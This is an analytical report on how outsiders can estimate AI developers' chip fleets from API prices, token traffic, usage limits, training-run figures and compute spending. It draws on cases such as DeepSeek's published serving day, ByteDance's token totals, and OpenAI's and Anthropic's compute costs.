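A developer that sells below marginal cost will find growth expensive, so it should raise its price or restrict sales when demand surges. Z.ai's token volume grew more than 40-fold in the first half of 2026, while its serving cost per token fell by 80%, as 凤凰网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026) reports. Its annualized cloud revenue rose about 22-fold between January and August. The periods don't quite match, but revenue per token seems to have roughly halved while cost per token fell to a fifth. That fits a service that became profitable through lower costs. (Part of the fall may come from customers sending more cached input, which is cheap to serve.)

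MiniMax's token volume in July was 20 times January's, but its annualized revenue in August was only four or five times February's. Revenue per token therefore fell by three-quarters or more. Gross margin also fell from the previous half-year, so MiniMax's costs probably did not fall as fast as its prices. It may have cut prices to gain market share, or it may have rented chips before the demand it expected arrived.

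DeepSeek raised its price as demand rose, although the old price was already well above cost. It had too few chips to serve everyone at $0.87, so it could earn more by charging more. A price increase can therefore be a sign of scarce chips rather than an earlier subsidy. By the autumn, DeepSeek's annualized revenue had more than doubled to $1 billion, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. But V4 Pro's output price had also more than doubled, even outside peak hours, so the extra revenue doesn't show that DeepSeek was serving more tokens.

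Some low prices last only because the seller limits sales. Alibaba offers programmers up to 90,000 requests a month for about 200 yuan ($28.50), but The Wire China reports that it releases the plan in small daily batches that sell out within minutes. At 10,000 tokens per request, a customer who used the full allowance would pay about three cents per million tokens, which is not a sound basis for estimating the model's size.

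### Subscriptions and price cuts in the United States

American developers also sell flat-rate subscriptions, for about $8 to $200 a month. The price per token depends on how much the customer uses. For the example model that costs $1.68 per million tokens to serve, a $200 subscription breaks even at 119 million tokens a month. Someone who uses 20 million pays $10 per million, and someone who uses a billion pays $0.20. The developer can profit on subscriptions as a whole while losing heavily on its most active users, so the low per-token prices those users report are poor evidence of serving costs. Chinese developers have largely dropped unlimited plans and now meter usage by tokens.

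Competition also affects American developers' prices. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. A week later it made Luna the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, with unlimited text conversations. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic abandoned a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. We can't tell from the new price alone whether OpenAI found a much cheaper way to run Luna, accepted a lower margin or did some of each.

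American and Chinese companies fund such decisions from similar sources. Rhodium Group found that the free cash flow of five large American technology companies fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and that they raised $163 billion in debt in those six months. But Chinese companies rely more on share sales and bank loans, so their low prices depend more on investor sentiment in the stock market.

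## How many chips do traffic and usage limits imply?

Price and generation speed bear on the size of a model. To estimate the serving fleet behind it, an analyst also needs to know how much text the model reads and writes. Machines work at very different rates in prefill and decode, so the calculation treats the two stages separately:

machines needed = input tokens / (prefill throughput × time) + output tokens / (decode throughput × time)

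The result is the average number of machines at work during the period. At busy hours an operator needs more.

### One day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek has published every quantity in this formula for a single day. It posted the figures on the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of a week of software releases, and DeepSeek's *open infra index* lists them under Day 6. Between noon on February 27 and noon on February 28, 2025, its V3 and R1 models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. An eight-chip machine processed an average of 73,700 tokens per second in prefill and 14,800 in decode. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

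608 × 10⁹ / (73,700 × 86,400) + 168 × 10⁹ / (14,800 × 86,400) = 95.5 + 131.4 = 226.9 machines

DeepSeek reported an average of 226.75 machines, or 1,814 H800s. The match is partly built into the calculation, because the throughputs are averages. If DeepSeek got them by dividing the day's tokens by the machine time spent on each stage, the formula just reverses that division. Testing the formula would require throughput figures from a source other than DeepSeek.

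SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports throughput per machine. The team, which develops open-source serving software, ran DeepSeek's model on 12 machines with eight H100s each. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, each machine handled 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second. At those rates, DeepSeek's traffic would have needed 222 machines, 2% below the true number.

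That agreement is mostly luck. DeepSeek's system reused stored results for 342 billion of the input tokens (56.3%). If the SGLang test used fresh text, as such tests usually do, its prefill rate applies only to the other 266 billion tokens, and the estimate falls to 146 machines, too low by a factor of 1.6. The test's shorter texts and steadier load probably account for much of the difference. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek's models had an average of 4,989 tokens of context behind each token they wrote, more than twice the length of the test's inputs.

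So an outsider who knew the model, the type of chip and the exact traffic could still have been wrong by a factor of 1.6. The average number of machines in use also understates the fleet, because DeepSeek used 278 at its peak, 23% more than the average.

### The "545%" margin

DeepSeek put the day's serving cost at $87,072. This is 1,814 chips × 24 hours × $2, the rent it assumed for one H800, and it leaves out salaries, research and training. DeepSeek then worked out what it would have earned by billing every token at R1's prices. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists these as $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 for uncached input and $2.19 for output:

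342,000 × $0.14 + 266,000 × $0.55 + 168,000 × $2.19 = $562,100

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding. The theoretical profit was therefore $474,955 a day (智东西, 2025), which is 545% of the cost and a gross margin of 84.5%.

Actual revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and API customers got a discount at night. DeepSeek needed to collect only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the cost of renting the chips.

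Free and discounted tokens also make revenue a poor guide to traffic. If DeepSeek earned a quarter of its theoretical revenue, an analyst who divided its actual revenue by R1's prices would have estimated a quarter of the tokens, and so a quarter of the chips.

### ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens

Most developers that publish their traffic give only a total. ByteDance said its Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, over ten times as many as a year earlier (证券时报, *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布*, 2026). That is 232 times DeepSeek's volume in February 2025. With DeepSeek's mix of tokens and throughput per chip, ByteDance would have needed about 421,000 H800s.

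The mix of input and output tokens alone could change this estimate a great deal. At DeepSeek's rates, 180 trillion tokens would occupy 226,000 chips if they were all input and 1.13 million if they were all output.

Throughput on newer hardware varies even more. SemiAnalysis measures it by replaying AI agents' coding sessions. It reports some results as cost per token, from which throughput can be calculated. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200 Performance per Dollar* prices a GB300 at $2.31 an hour and puts its lowest cost at $0.008 per million tokens, so the chip must process 289 million tokens an hour, or about 80,000 per second. The table divides ByteDance's 2.08 billion tokens per second by several such rates, including rates for GLM 5.3 from SemiAnalysis' comparisons of other chips.

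| Chip and model | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip, input and output | Chips needed for 180 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, GLM 5.3 (8-bit) | 64 | 844 | 2.5 million |
| H800, DeepSeek's fleet in February 2025 | 20–22 | 4,950 | 421,000 |
| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro (4-bit) | 234 | 5,800 | 357,000 |
| AMD MI355X, GLM 5.3 (4-bit) | 82 | 17,400 | 120,000 |
| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro (4-bit) | 168 | 22,000 | 94,000 |
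| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro (4-bit) | 103 | 80,000 | 26,000 |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of 95. The rows also differ in model and number format, so the table does not rank the chips. The top row is implausible because an H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as an H100, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that all of China had only about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The bottom row would require ByteDance to run its whole service on some of the best American chips at close to their highest measured throughput. Without these two rows, the range is roughly 90,000 to 420,000 chips, plus a reserve for busy hours, if Doubao's models are about as demanding as the ones in the table.

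ByteDance's token total may not consist only of text from large models. The company named AI-generated video, along with programming and agents, as a reason for the total's growth, and rates measured on text don't apply to video. The total presumably also includes tokens from smaller Doubao models, which need much less computation per token.

Published token counts can also disagree with each other. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) gives a national total for March 2026, and TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives one for June. ByteDance announced at the start of April that it had passed 120 trillion tokens a day, according to a headline beside 李 (2026), *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*, which itself reports more than 180 trillion. If all these figures counted the same thing, daily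 usage in the rest of China would have grown 16-fold in three months, from 20 trillion to 320 trillion tokens, while ByteDance's grew by half. More likely, the two national totals use different definitions.

Cloud statistics would lead to an underestimate instead. 证券时报 gives ByteDance's cloud unit 49.5% of the 1,944 trillion tokens that China's public clouds processed in 2025, or 2.6 trillion a day. ByteDance's own count was already somewhere below 18 trillion a day by mid-2025. Most of its traffic seems to come from its own apps, which a survey of cloud customers would miss.

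### Context, caches and memory

We can see how the workload affects the answer by recalculating DeepSeek's day with one assumption changed at a time. The average of 73,700 input tokens per second includes cached tokens. If those took no time to process, a machine in prefill averaged about 32,200 uncached tokens per second.

| Assumption | Machines needed |
|---|---|
| As reported, with 56% of input cached | 227 |
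| No cached input | 350 |
| 95% of input cached | 142 |
| Decode at the rate in SGLang's test | 183 |
| Twice the active parameters, with both rates halved | 454 |

A 95% cache rate is realistic for agents because they resend the whole history of a task at each step. In the sessions collected for SemiAnalysis' benchmark in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the median request to DeepSeek V4 had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and caches could supply more than 95% of the input. By comparison, DeepSeek's users in 2025 sent 3.6 input tokens for every output token.

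On paper, a machine with DeepSeek's 2025 rates would process almost 14 times as many tokens per second of this agent traffic as of the 2025 mix. A developer's token count could therefore rise tenfold without any new chips as its users switch from chatbots to agents. An analyst who scaled up DeepSeek's 2025 fleet in proportion to tokens would then overestimate the fleet tenfold.

Long contexts reduce this saving because they fill the memory. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token (576 values in each of 61 layers, at two bytes each), so a context of 4,989 tokens takes up 0.35 gigabytes and one of 88,000 takes up 6.2. A machine with 300 gigabytes free could hold about 850 of the shorter contexts but only 48 of the longer ones. With so few requests in a batch, each read of the parameters serves fewer users. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes memory capacity as a limit that the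 usual calculations omit. A system can reach it while its arithmetic units and memory bandwidth are both partly idle.

A larger model leaves less memory for users' text because its parameters take up more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more memory than its B200, but when Quilici and colleagues served DeepSeek V4 Pro on both, the B300 setup had room for about 43 million tokens of context, nearly twice the B200 setup's 22 million. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on a single eight-chip B200 server.

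Cheap storage can also substitute for chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by WEKA, which sells storage systems, and the cloud company Nebius. They ran 512 simultaneous agent sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro on one eight-chip machine, for eight hours in each configuration. When the machine could keep old context only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its prefill work repeated earlier calculations. With shared solid-state drives, it produced 3.7 times as many output tokens. WEKA has an interest in that result, but the mechanism is plausible, and outsiders can't see how much storage a developer has installed.

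The estimated number of chips also depends on software. In the first 26 days after DeepSeek V4's release, engineers improved its performance on AMD chips more than 100-fold, according to SemiAnalysis. The starting point was unusually bad because the software barely worked at first. Still, using a throughput figure from a model's launch week to estimate the fleet a month later could make the fleet seem many times larger than it is.

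By contrast, an analyst who divides traffic by a system's highest benchmarked throughput will count too few chips, because an operator that wants satisfied users will stop short of that throughput. In results that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026, an Nvidia Vera Rubin system generated 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 with five. But at the higher load, one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. Nexithon Technologies recommends measuring *goodput*, the number of requests per second that finish within set time limits. Beyond some load, goodput falls while throughput keeps rising.

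### Why FLOP/s misjudges serving capacity

Memory and communication often limit serving, so a fleet's peak arithmetic rate is a poor measure of how many users it can serve. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for arithmetic, memory and communication (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index rates chips in GB300 equivalents on a fixed set of agent workloads.

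According to Nexithon Technologies' summary of the main result, a GB300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s of an H100 but roughly 25 times its capacity for serving agents. Part of the advantage comes from the network that connects the chips. The GB300 and the B300 use the same generation of silicon, but Nvidia links GB300s in groups of 72 and B300s in groups of eight. Epoch's model gives the GB300 about 1.9 times the B300's capacity per chip.

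An estimate of the serving fleet in H100-equivalents can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose that traffic implies a fleet with the serving capacity of 250,000 H100s. The developer could own 250,000 H100s, or it could own 10,000 GB300s, which have the arithmetic capacity of only 25,000 H100s. An analyst who treated 250,000 H100-equivalents as a measure of training capacity would greatly overestimate what a developer with the GB300s could train.

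The factor of 25 comes from a model of long agent sessions and shouldn't be applied to short chats, where memory matters less. Measurements show a difference in the same direction. Quilici and colleagues found that B300s in 4-bit format gave 12 times the performance per dollar of H100s on Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

Serving capacity and compute also grow at different rates. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A developer whose traffic quadrupled that year may have bought chips no faster than the rest of the industry.

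A chip with low FLOP/s can also do better in serving than that figure implies. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* compares two chips, one with 17.9% of the other's peak FLOP/s. The weaker chip was only 7% behind with eight users, and 64% behind with 256. Small batches leave arithmetic units idle on both chips, so the stronger chip's advantage appears only under load. An analyst who worked from FLOP/s would underestimate the serving capacity of a laboratory with many such chips, by an amount that depends on how busy they are.

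### What a usage limit shows

Developers that can't meet demand ration it through quotas, queues or higher prices. A limit becomes necessary when

demand > total chips × share assigned to the service × throughput per chip

The limit shows that the left side is larger, but not which factor on the right is small. Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips and assigns 2% of them to its free chatbot, while another has 5,000 and assigns half. If both chatbots run the same model and have the same number of users, the first developer must impose limits sooner, even though it has 20 times as many chips.

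A usage limit is more useful when combined with a traffic figure. While a service is turning users away, its machines are presumably near capacity, so the analyst can at least rule out a large idle reserve.

DeepSeek first rationed use by raising prices. Jiang reported that on June 29, 2026, DeepSeek told API customers it would double its V4 prices from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time. A million output tokens from V4 Pro would cost 12 yuan ($1.77) in those hours and 6 yuan at other times. DeepSeek said it wanted to distribute resources better and make the service more stable.

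Those seven hours are the Chinese working day without the lunch break. If traffic during them is twice as heavy as at other times, a fleet large enough for the peak does only 65% of the work it could. If customers respond to the surcharge by moving a fifth of their peak traffic to quieter hours, the same daily volume needs 20% fewer chips. A surcharge would be worthwhile for a fleet of any size, so it mainly shows when DeepSeek's chips are busy rather than how many it has.

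In November 2026, DeepSeek restricted use of its free chatbot. Notices in the app from November 15 cited insufficient computing power, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026). DeepSeek would no longer continue long conversations that had been idle for 72 hours, and it would read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) adds that some users reached a new daily quota in less than two hours, and that DeepSeek had cut the limit on a single input to about 40,000 characters.

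Of these measures, shorter inputs reduce prefill, and daily quotas reduce both prefill and decode. Ending idle conversations frees storage and avoids reprocessing a long history if the stored results are gone. The shortage therefore doesn't seem confined to one stage of serving.

An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may have to choose between training, its paid API and free chat. The API was the obvious one to protect, because it earns a high margin while free users bring in nothing. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model that week on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers. So DeepSeek could have taken chips away from free users even if it had more chips than ever.

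A real shortage of chips seems to explain DeepSeek's limits better than a plan to sell subscriptions does, at least in the part of the fleet that serves free users. A developer found code for managing quotas on DeepSeek's website, with references to a "coding plan", and users speculated that the company would start selling subscriptions. But DeepSeek had no paid plan to offer the users it turned away, some of whom said they would pay. A company that imposed limits mainly to sell subscriptions would probably have had a plan ready.

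Caixin's analysis links the limits to a slower pace of new models at several Chinese laboratories, which are looking for growth in applications instead. If DeepSeek were rationing users to free chips for training a much larger model, an unusually strong release should follow within months. Rationing together with slower releases fits a shortage of total compute better, though laboratories can slow down for many other reasons.

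### Limits at richer companies

American developers with far more chips have imposed limits as well. In March 2025 OpenAI temporarily restricted image generation in ChatGPT because demand had overloaded its GPUs, and in August 2025 Anthropic added weekly caps to its paid Claude plans. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. DeepSeek's reported infrastructure spending from January to July was about 11 billion yuan, or $1.6 billion, so Anthropic was spending about 14 times as much per month. (The two figures may cover different items.)

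Ranking developers' compute by the strictness of their usage limits could easily put them in the wrong order. More capable models attract more paying customers who run agents for hours at a time. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. If so, even companies that buy chips very quickly will have to ration usage. Small companies can also limit paying customers, as with Moonshot's suspended subscriptions.

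The absence of a limit is just as ambiguous. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna, whose API price it had just cut by 80%. It may have had spare chips, or it may have chosen a model that needs few.

### Chips that move between serving and training

A developer can relax its usage limits without adding chips. If it has 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 of them for a training run, the end of the run could raise its serving capacity 2.5-fold. An outsider might take this for the arrival of 6,000 new chips. When the next run starts, tighter limits could look like the result of a surge in demand.

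DeepSeek moves machines in this way every day. It disclosed a peak of 278 machines and an average of 226.75, so quiet hours free 1,230 machine-hours a day, or 9,840 GPU-hours. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, so repeating it on this spare capacity would have taken 283 days. The capacity is useful for experiments but far too small for training a leading model, which also needs chips without daily interruptions.

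DeepSeek wrote that it used "all nodes" for serving when the load was high. Taken literally, this would limit its total compute to about 2,224 H800s, slightly more than the 2,048 it used to train V3. If the outside estimate of 50,000 GPUs is right, DeepSeek must have meant all the nodes in one pool. The traffic data fit both readings, because they cover only the nodes that were answering users.

Cunningham estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips fall much further behind Nvidia's in training than in serving. A laboratory with both kinds therefore has good reason to serve users on the Ascends and train on the Nvidia chips. If it receives a large delivery of Ascends, it may loosen its usage limits considerably, while its capacity to train leading models grows much less than its serving capacity.

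### Traffic on other companies' chips

Other companies can serve an open-weight model on their own chips, so the model's popularity is weak evidence of how many chips its developer has. Yicai Global reported that OpenRouter users sent and received 59.2 trillion tokens with V4.1 Flash in the week to November 15, 2026. That is 8.5 trillion a day, 11 times what DeepSeek's entire service handled on the day for which it disclosed figures. At 2025 throughput, this traffic would occupy almost 20,000 H800s.

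But OpenRouter can divide requests among all the companies that host a model, so DeepSeek's own machines may have answered only some of them. The figure also leaves out DeepSeek's app and the customers who use its API directly. It could therefore be higher or lower than DeepSeek's total traffic. To use it, an analyst would need OpenRouter's breakdown by host and an estimate of the share of DeepSeek's traffic that comes through OpenRouter.

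A model also needs more chips in total when it is spread over many hosts. Ten hosts with a tenth of the traffic each will run smaller batches than one large host, so they will use more chips for the same number of tokens. By Aleph Alpha's reasoning, this loss of efficiency is greatest for a mixture of experts. An estimate based on the model's total traffic and DeepSeek's own efficiency would therefore be too low for the chips used by all hosts together, and might still be too high for those used by DeepSeek.

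Direct competitors now distribute each other's models. *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026) reports that ByteDance's office product has offered versions of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek alongside Doubao since November 12. On November 18, ByteDance reported that the product had more than eight million daily users. If ByteDance runs the other developers' models on its own chips, that traffic adds to the chips ByteDance needs, but a count of Doubao tokens would leave it out. If ByteDance calls the developers' APIs instead, the traffic runs on the chips those developers use. *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026) notes that the product also shows how fast each model uses up a customer's quota. The differences between models may reflect relative serving costs, but like any price they also include whatever markup ByteDance chooses.

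## How does the compute behind one model relate to all the compute a developer has?

Training one model and answering users take up only part of a developer's chips. To work out total compute from either one, an analyst has to estimate how much the developer uses for everything else. An analyst who starts from training compute must also convert FLOP into a number of chips.

### From FLOP to chips

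The hardware formula for training compute can be turned around:

chips = training compute / (time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization)

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 7.0 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak. About 9,800 chips can finish it in 30 days, 3,300 in 90 days and 1,100 in nine months.

A long training run ties a developer to the chips and methods it started with, while a competitor that starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI found that training times for leading models have grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, but it puts the economic limit at about nine months. Dividing a run's chip-hours by nine months therefore gives a rough minimum for the number of chips the developer has. It doesn't give a maximum, because the developer may have any number of chips that weren't used in the run.

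Developers often publish only one of the two figures the calculation needs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B but no number of chips. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, it lists 2,016 H800s but no duration. Even both figures for gpt-oss would be of almost no use for estimating OpenAI's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which could supply 2.1 million H100-hours in about five and a half hours.

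### What the other chips do

Before a final training run, developers test ideas in smaller runs, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development (R&D) compute spending that went to final runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and the final runs behind its released models cost 9.6% of that. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

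All three percentages are rough. OpenAI's depends heavily on the cost of GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The low values together give a cost of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. MiniMax's percentage falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4 to 23.5%, if the training runs for Hailuo, its family of video models, are excluded. Z.ai's spending figure covers only fees to outside providers, so the true share is lower if Z.ai also did research on its own machines.

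The percentages also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips spend more time idle during experiments than during a final run, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look for errors. If final runs take 10% of the R&D budget and reach 35% utilization, while everything else averages 15%, the final runs perform 21% of the FLOP. An analyst estimating the number of chips needs the 10% figure, because an idle chip costs as much as a busy one.

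Reinforcement learning uses more chip time per FLOP than pretraining, because the model spends much of that time writing out attempts at problems. Its cost can still look tiny next to a developer's whole budget. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the reinforcement learning stage of training MiniMax's M1 model at 512 H800s for three weeks, or $0.53 million. That is 0.4% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year to September 2025.

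A developer's newest model can use less training compute than its predecessor while the developer's total compute grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model because it lacked the time and the compute for experiments to do the same at GPT-4.5's scale. OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who judged OpenAI's total compute by its latest final training run would have wrongly concluded that it was shrinking.

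The share of compute spending that goes to serving varies just as much. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, about a quarter of its compute spending, and the share rose to roughly half in 2025. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of that expense went to serving customers.

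| Developer and period | Compute spending | Final runs as a share of R&D compute | Serving as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 9.6% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | Unknown | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Unknown | Under a third |
| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million (R&D only) | 22.6% | Unknown |
| Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million (R&D only) | 12.3% | Unknown |

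OpenAI's figures for 2024 come from documents it showed investors in September of that year, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over several years.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of people confusing the compute for one training run with a developer's total compute. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million H800-hours, which is 57 days on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Extending the model to longer texts took 119,000 of the hours, and post-training took only 5,000. The $5.576 million doesn't include the cost of making the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason during post-training.

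DeepSeek's reported figures for training V3 fit the model's size, though some people doubted them, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% less than DeepSeek reported. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3, and about 11 times as many FLOP. DeepSeek therefore didn't need implausibly high performance from each chip.

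These checks concern only the training run. They are compatible with the estimate by Patel and colleagues that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, because V3's cluster would have been 4% of them. The rest could have been used for experiments, for serving users or by the hedge fund. The dollar figures also measure different things, since the $5.6 million is rent for 57 days and the estimated $1.6 billion is for servers that last for years.

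DeepSeek published its $5.6 million figure in December 2024 and stated clearly what it excluded, but the figure became famous only in late January 2025, after R1's release made DeepSeek's chatbot popular. Many reports then presented it as the cost of R1, or of everything DeepSeek had done, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

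DeepSeek-V3's final training run was cheap, but by a far smaller factor than headlines implied. It cost $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the final run for Llama 3.1-405B would have cost $62 million, or 11 times as much. OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 was about 900 times the cost of V3's run, but that ratio compares a year of research with a single run.

A similar number circulated in November 2025, when CNBC reported, citing an unnamed source, that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, replied on Reddit that the figure was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it was research and experiments.

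### A range for total compute

An analyst can start with a minimum:

total chips ≥ the larger of (chips in the training run, chips serving users at the peak)

Adding the sizes of a developer's training cluster and serving fleet is safe only with evidence that the developer needed both at once. DeepSeek's training cluster had 2,048 H800s and its serving fleet peaked at 2,224, so without that evidence, we can conclude only that DeepSeek had at least 2,224 H800s.

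To go beyond the minimum, the analyst needs shares like those in the table:

total chips = training chip-hours / (f × r × hours in the period)

Here f is the run's share of R&D compute and r is the share of all compute that goes to R&D. The formula uses chip-hours because the shares describe a whole year's spending, and a run can occupy a far larger share of the fleet while it lasts. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily during 2024, it had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the middle of the year, so training GPT-4.5 took up between a fifth and half of them, even though final runs accounted for only 7% of the year's compute spending.

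Plausible values are 5 to 25% for f and 50 to 75% for r. V3's 2.788 million hours equal 318 chips running for a year, so the formula gives 1,700 to 12,700 chips, and the minimum raises the lower end to 2,224. The outside estimate of 50,000 chips is about four times the upper end and would mean that V3's final run used only 0.6% of a year's capacity. That is possible, since DeepSeek trained other models that year, High-Flyer used some of the chips, and some chips may have arrived after the run. Patel and colleagues may also have overestimated the total.

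The range is wider when the training compute is itself an estimate. Suppose a closed model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, within a factor of 4.2 (the uncertainty of the recall-based estimate for Qwen3.7 Max), and utilization was 40%, within a factor of 1.3. With both shares in the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, the developer would have about 11,700 H100-equivalents.

| What the analyst doesn't know exactly | Range if errors are independent | Range if all errors have the same direction |
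|---|---|---|
| The two shares | 5,100–27,000 | 4,300–32,000 |
| The shares, training compute and utilization | 2,200–63,000 | 780–175,000 |
| The same, but traffic requires at least 5,000 chips | 5,000–63,000 | 5,000–175,000 |

If the errors are independent, the upper end of the second range is 29 times the lower end. Traffic data reduces that ratio to 13, but only by raising the lower end. To lower the upper end, the analyst needs evidence about the developer's money, power supply or data centers.

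Growth adds another error, because the formula gives an average for the year. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A fleet that quadruples steadily over a year ends the year 1.8 times as large as its average, so a range based on last year's model may already be too low when the model comes out.

The method also works better for independent laboratories than for large technology companies. Alibaba uses its chips for cloud customers and its other businesses as well as for its Qwen models, so shares from OpenAI or MiniMax can't be used to estimate its total compute.

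### Chips that belong to someone else

A developer's total compute includes the chips it rents, so counting chips by owner can give a badly wrong estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes Anthropic's agreement to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A count by owner would still list those chips under xAI. The same method could overestimate the compute of Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's median estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.58 million.

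A developer's spending on cloud services can be used to estimate how many chips it rents. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. At $2 per H100-hour, that pays for an average of 913,000 H100-equivalents over the year. Epoch AI's estimates, which are based on OpenAI's power capacity, rise from 386,000 to 1.74 million over the same year, which gives an average of 900,000 if growth was at a constant percentage rate. The two averages are this close partly because of the price assumed. Prices from $1.50 to $3 would give averages from 1.2 million down to 610,000.

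The hourly price of a chip is harder to guess when chips are scarce. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus capacity. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy 856,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times the number in Colossus 1. The deal also includes part of Colossus 2, which explains some of the difference, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may also be paying a large premium.

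Anthropic's later accounts show the same problem. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts its compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the quarterly average for the first half. But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of its compute that quarter was under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. If short-term compute cost 50% more and Anthropic had paid long-term prices before, its capacity grew 1.9-fold while its spending grew 2.2-fold.

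Cloud companies also run OpenAI's models on their own chips for their own customers. OpenAI gets some of the revenue but doesn't control the hardware. Including the compute Microsoft uses for this might add about 25% to OpenAI's total for 2025, so two analysts could differ by that much simply because they define "OpenAI's compute" differently.

Chinese laboratories also rent compute. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax uses only cloud services for its R&D compute and that Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers. One therefore could not estimate MiniMax's research capacity from records of its own chip purchases.

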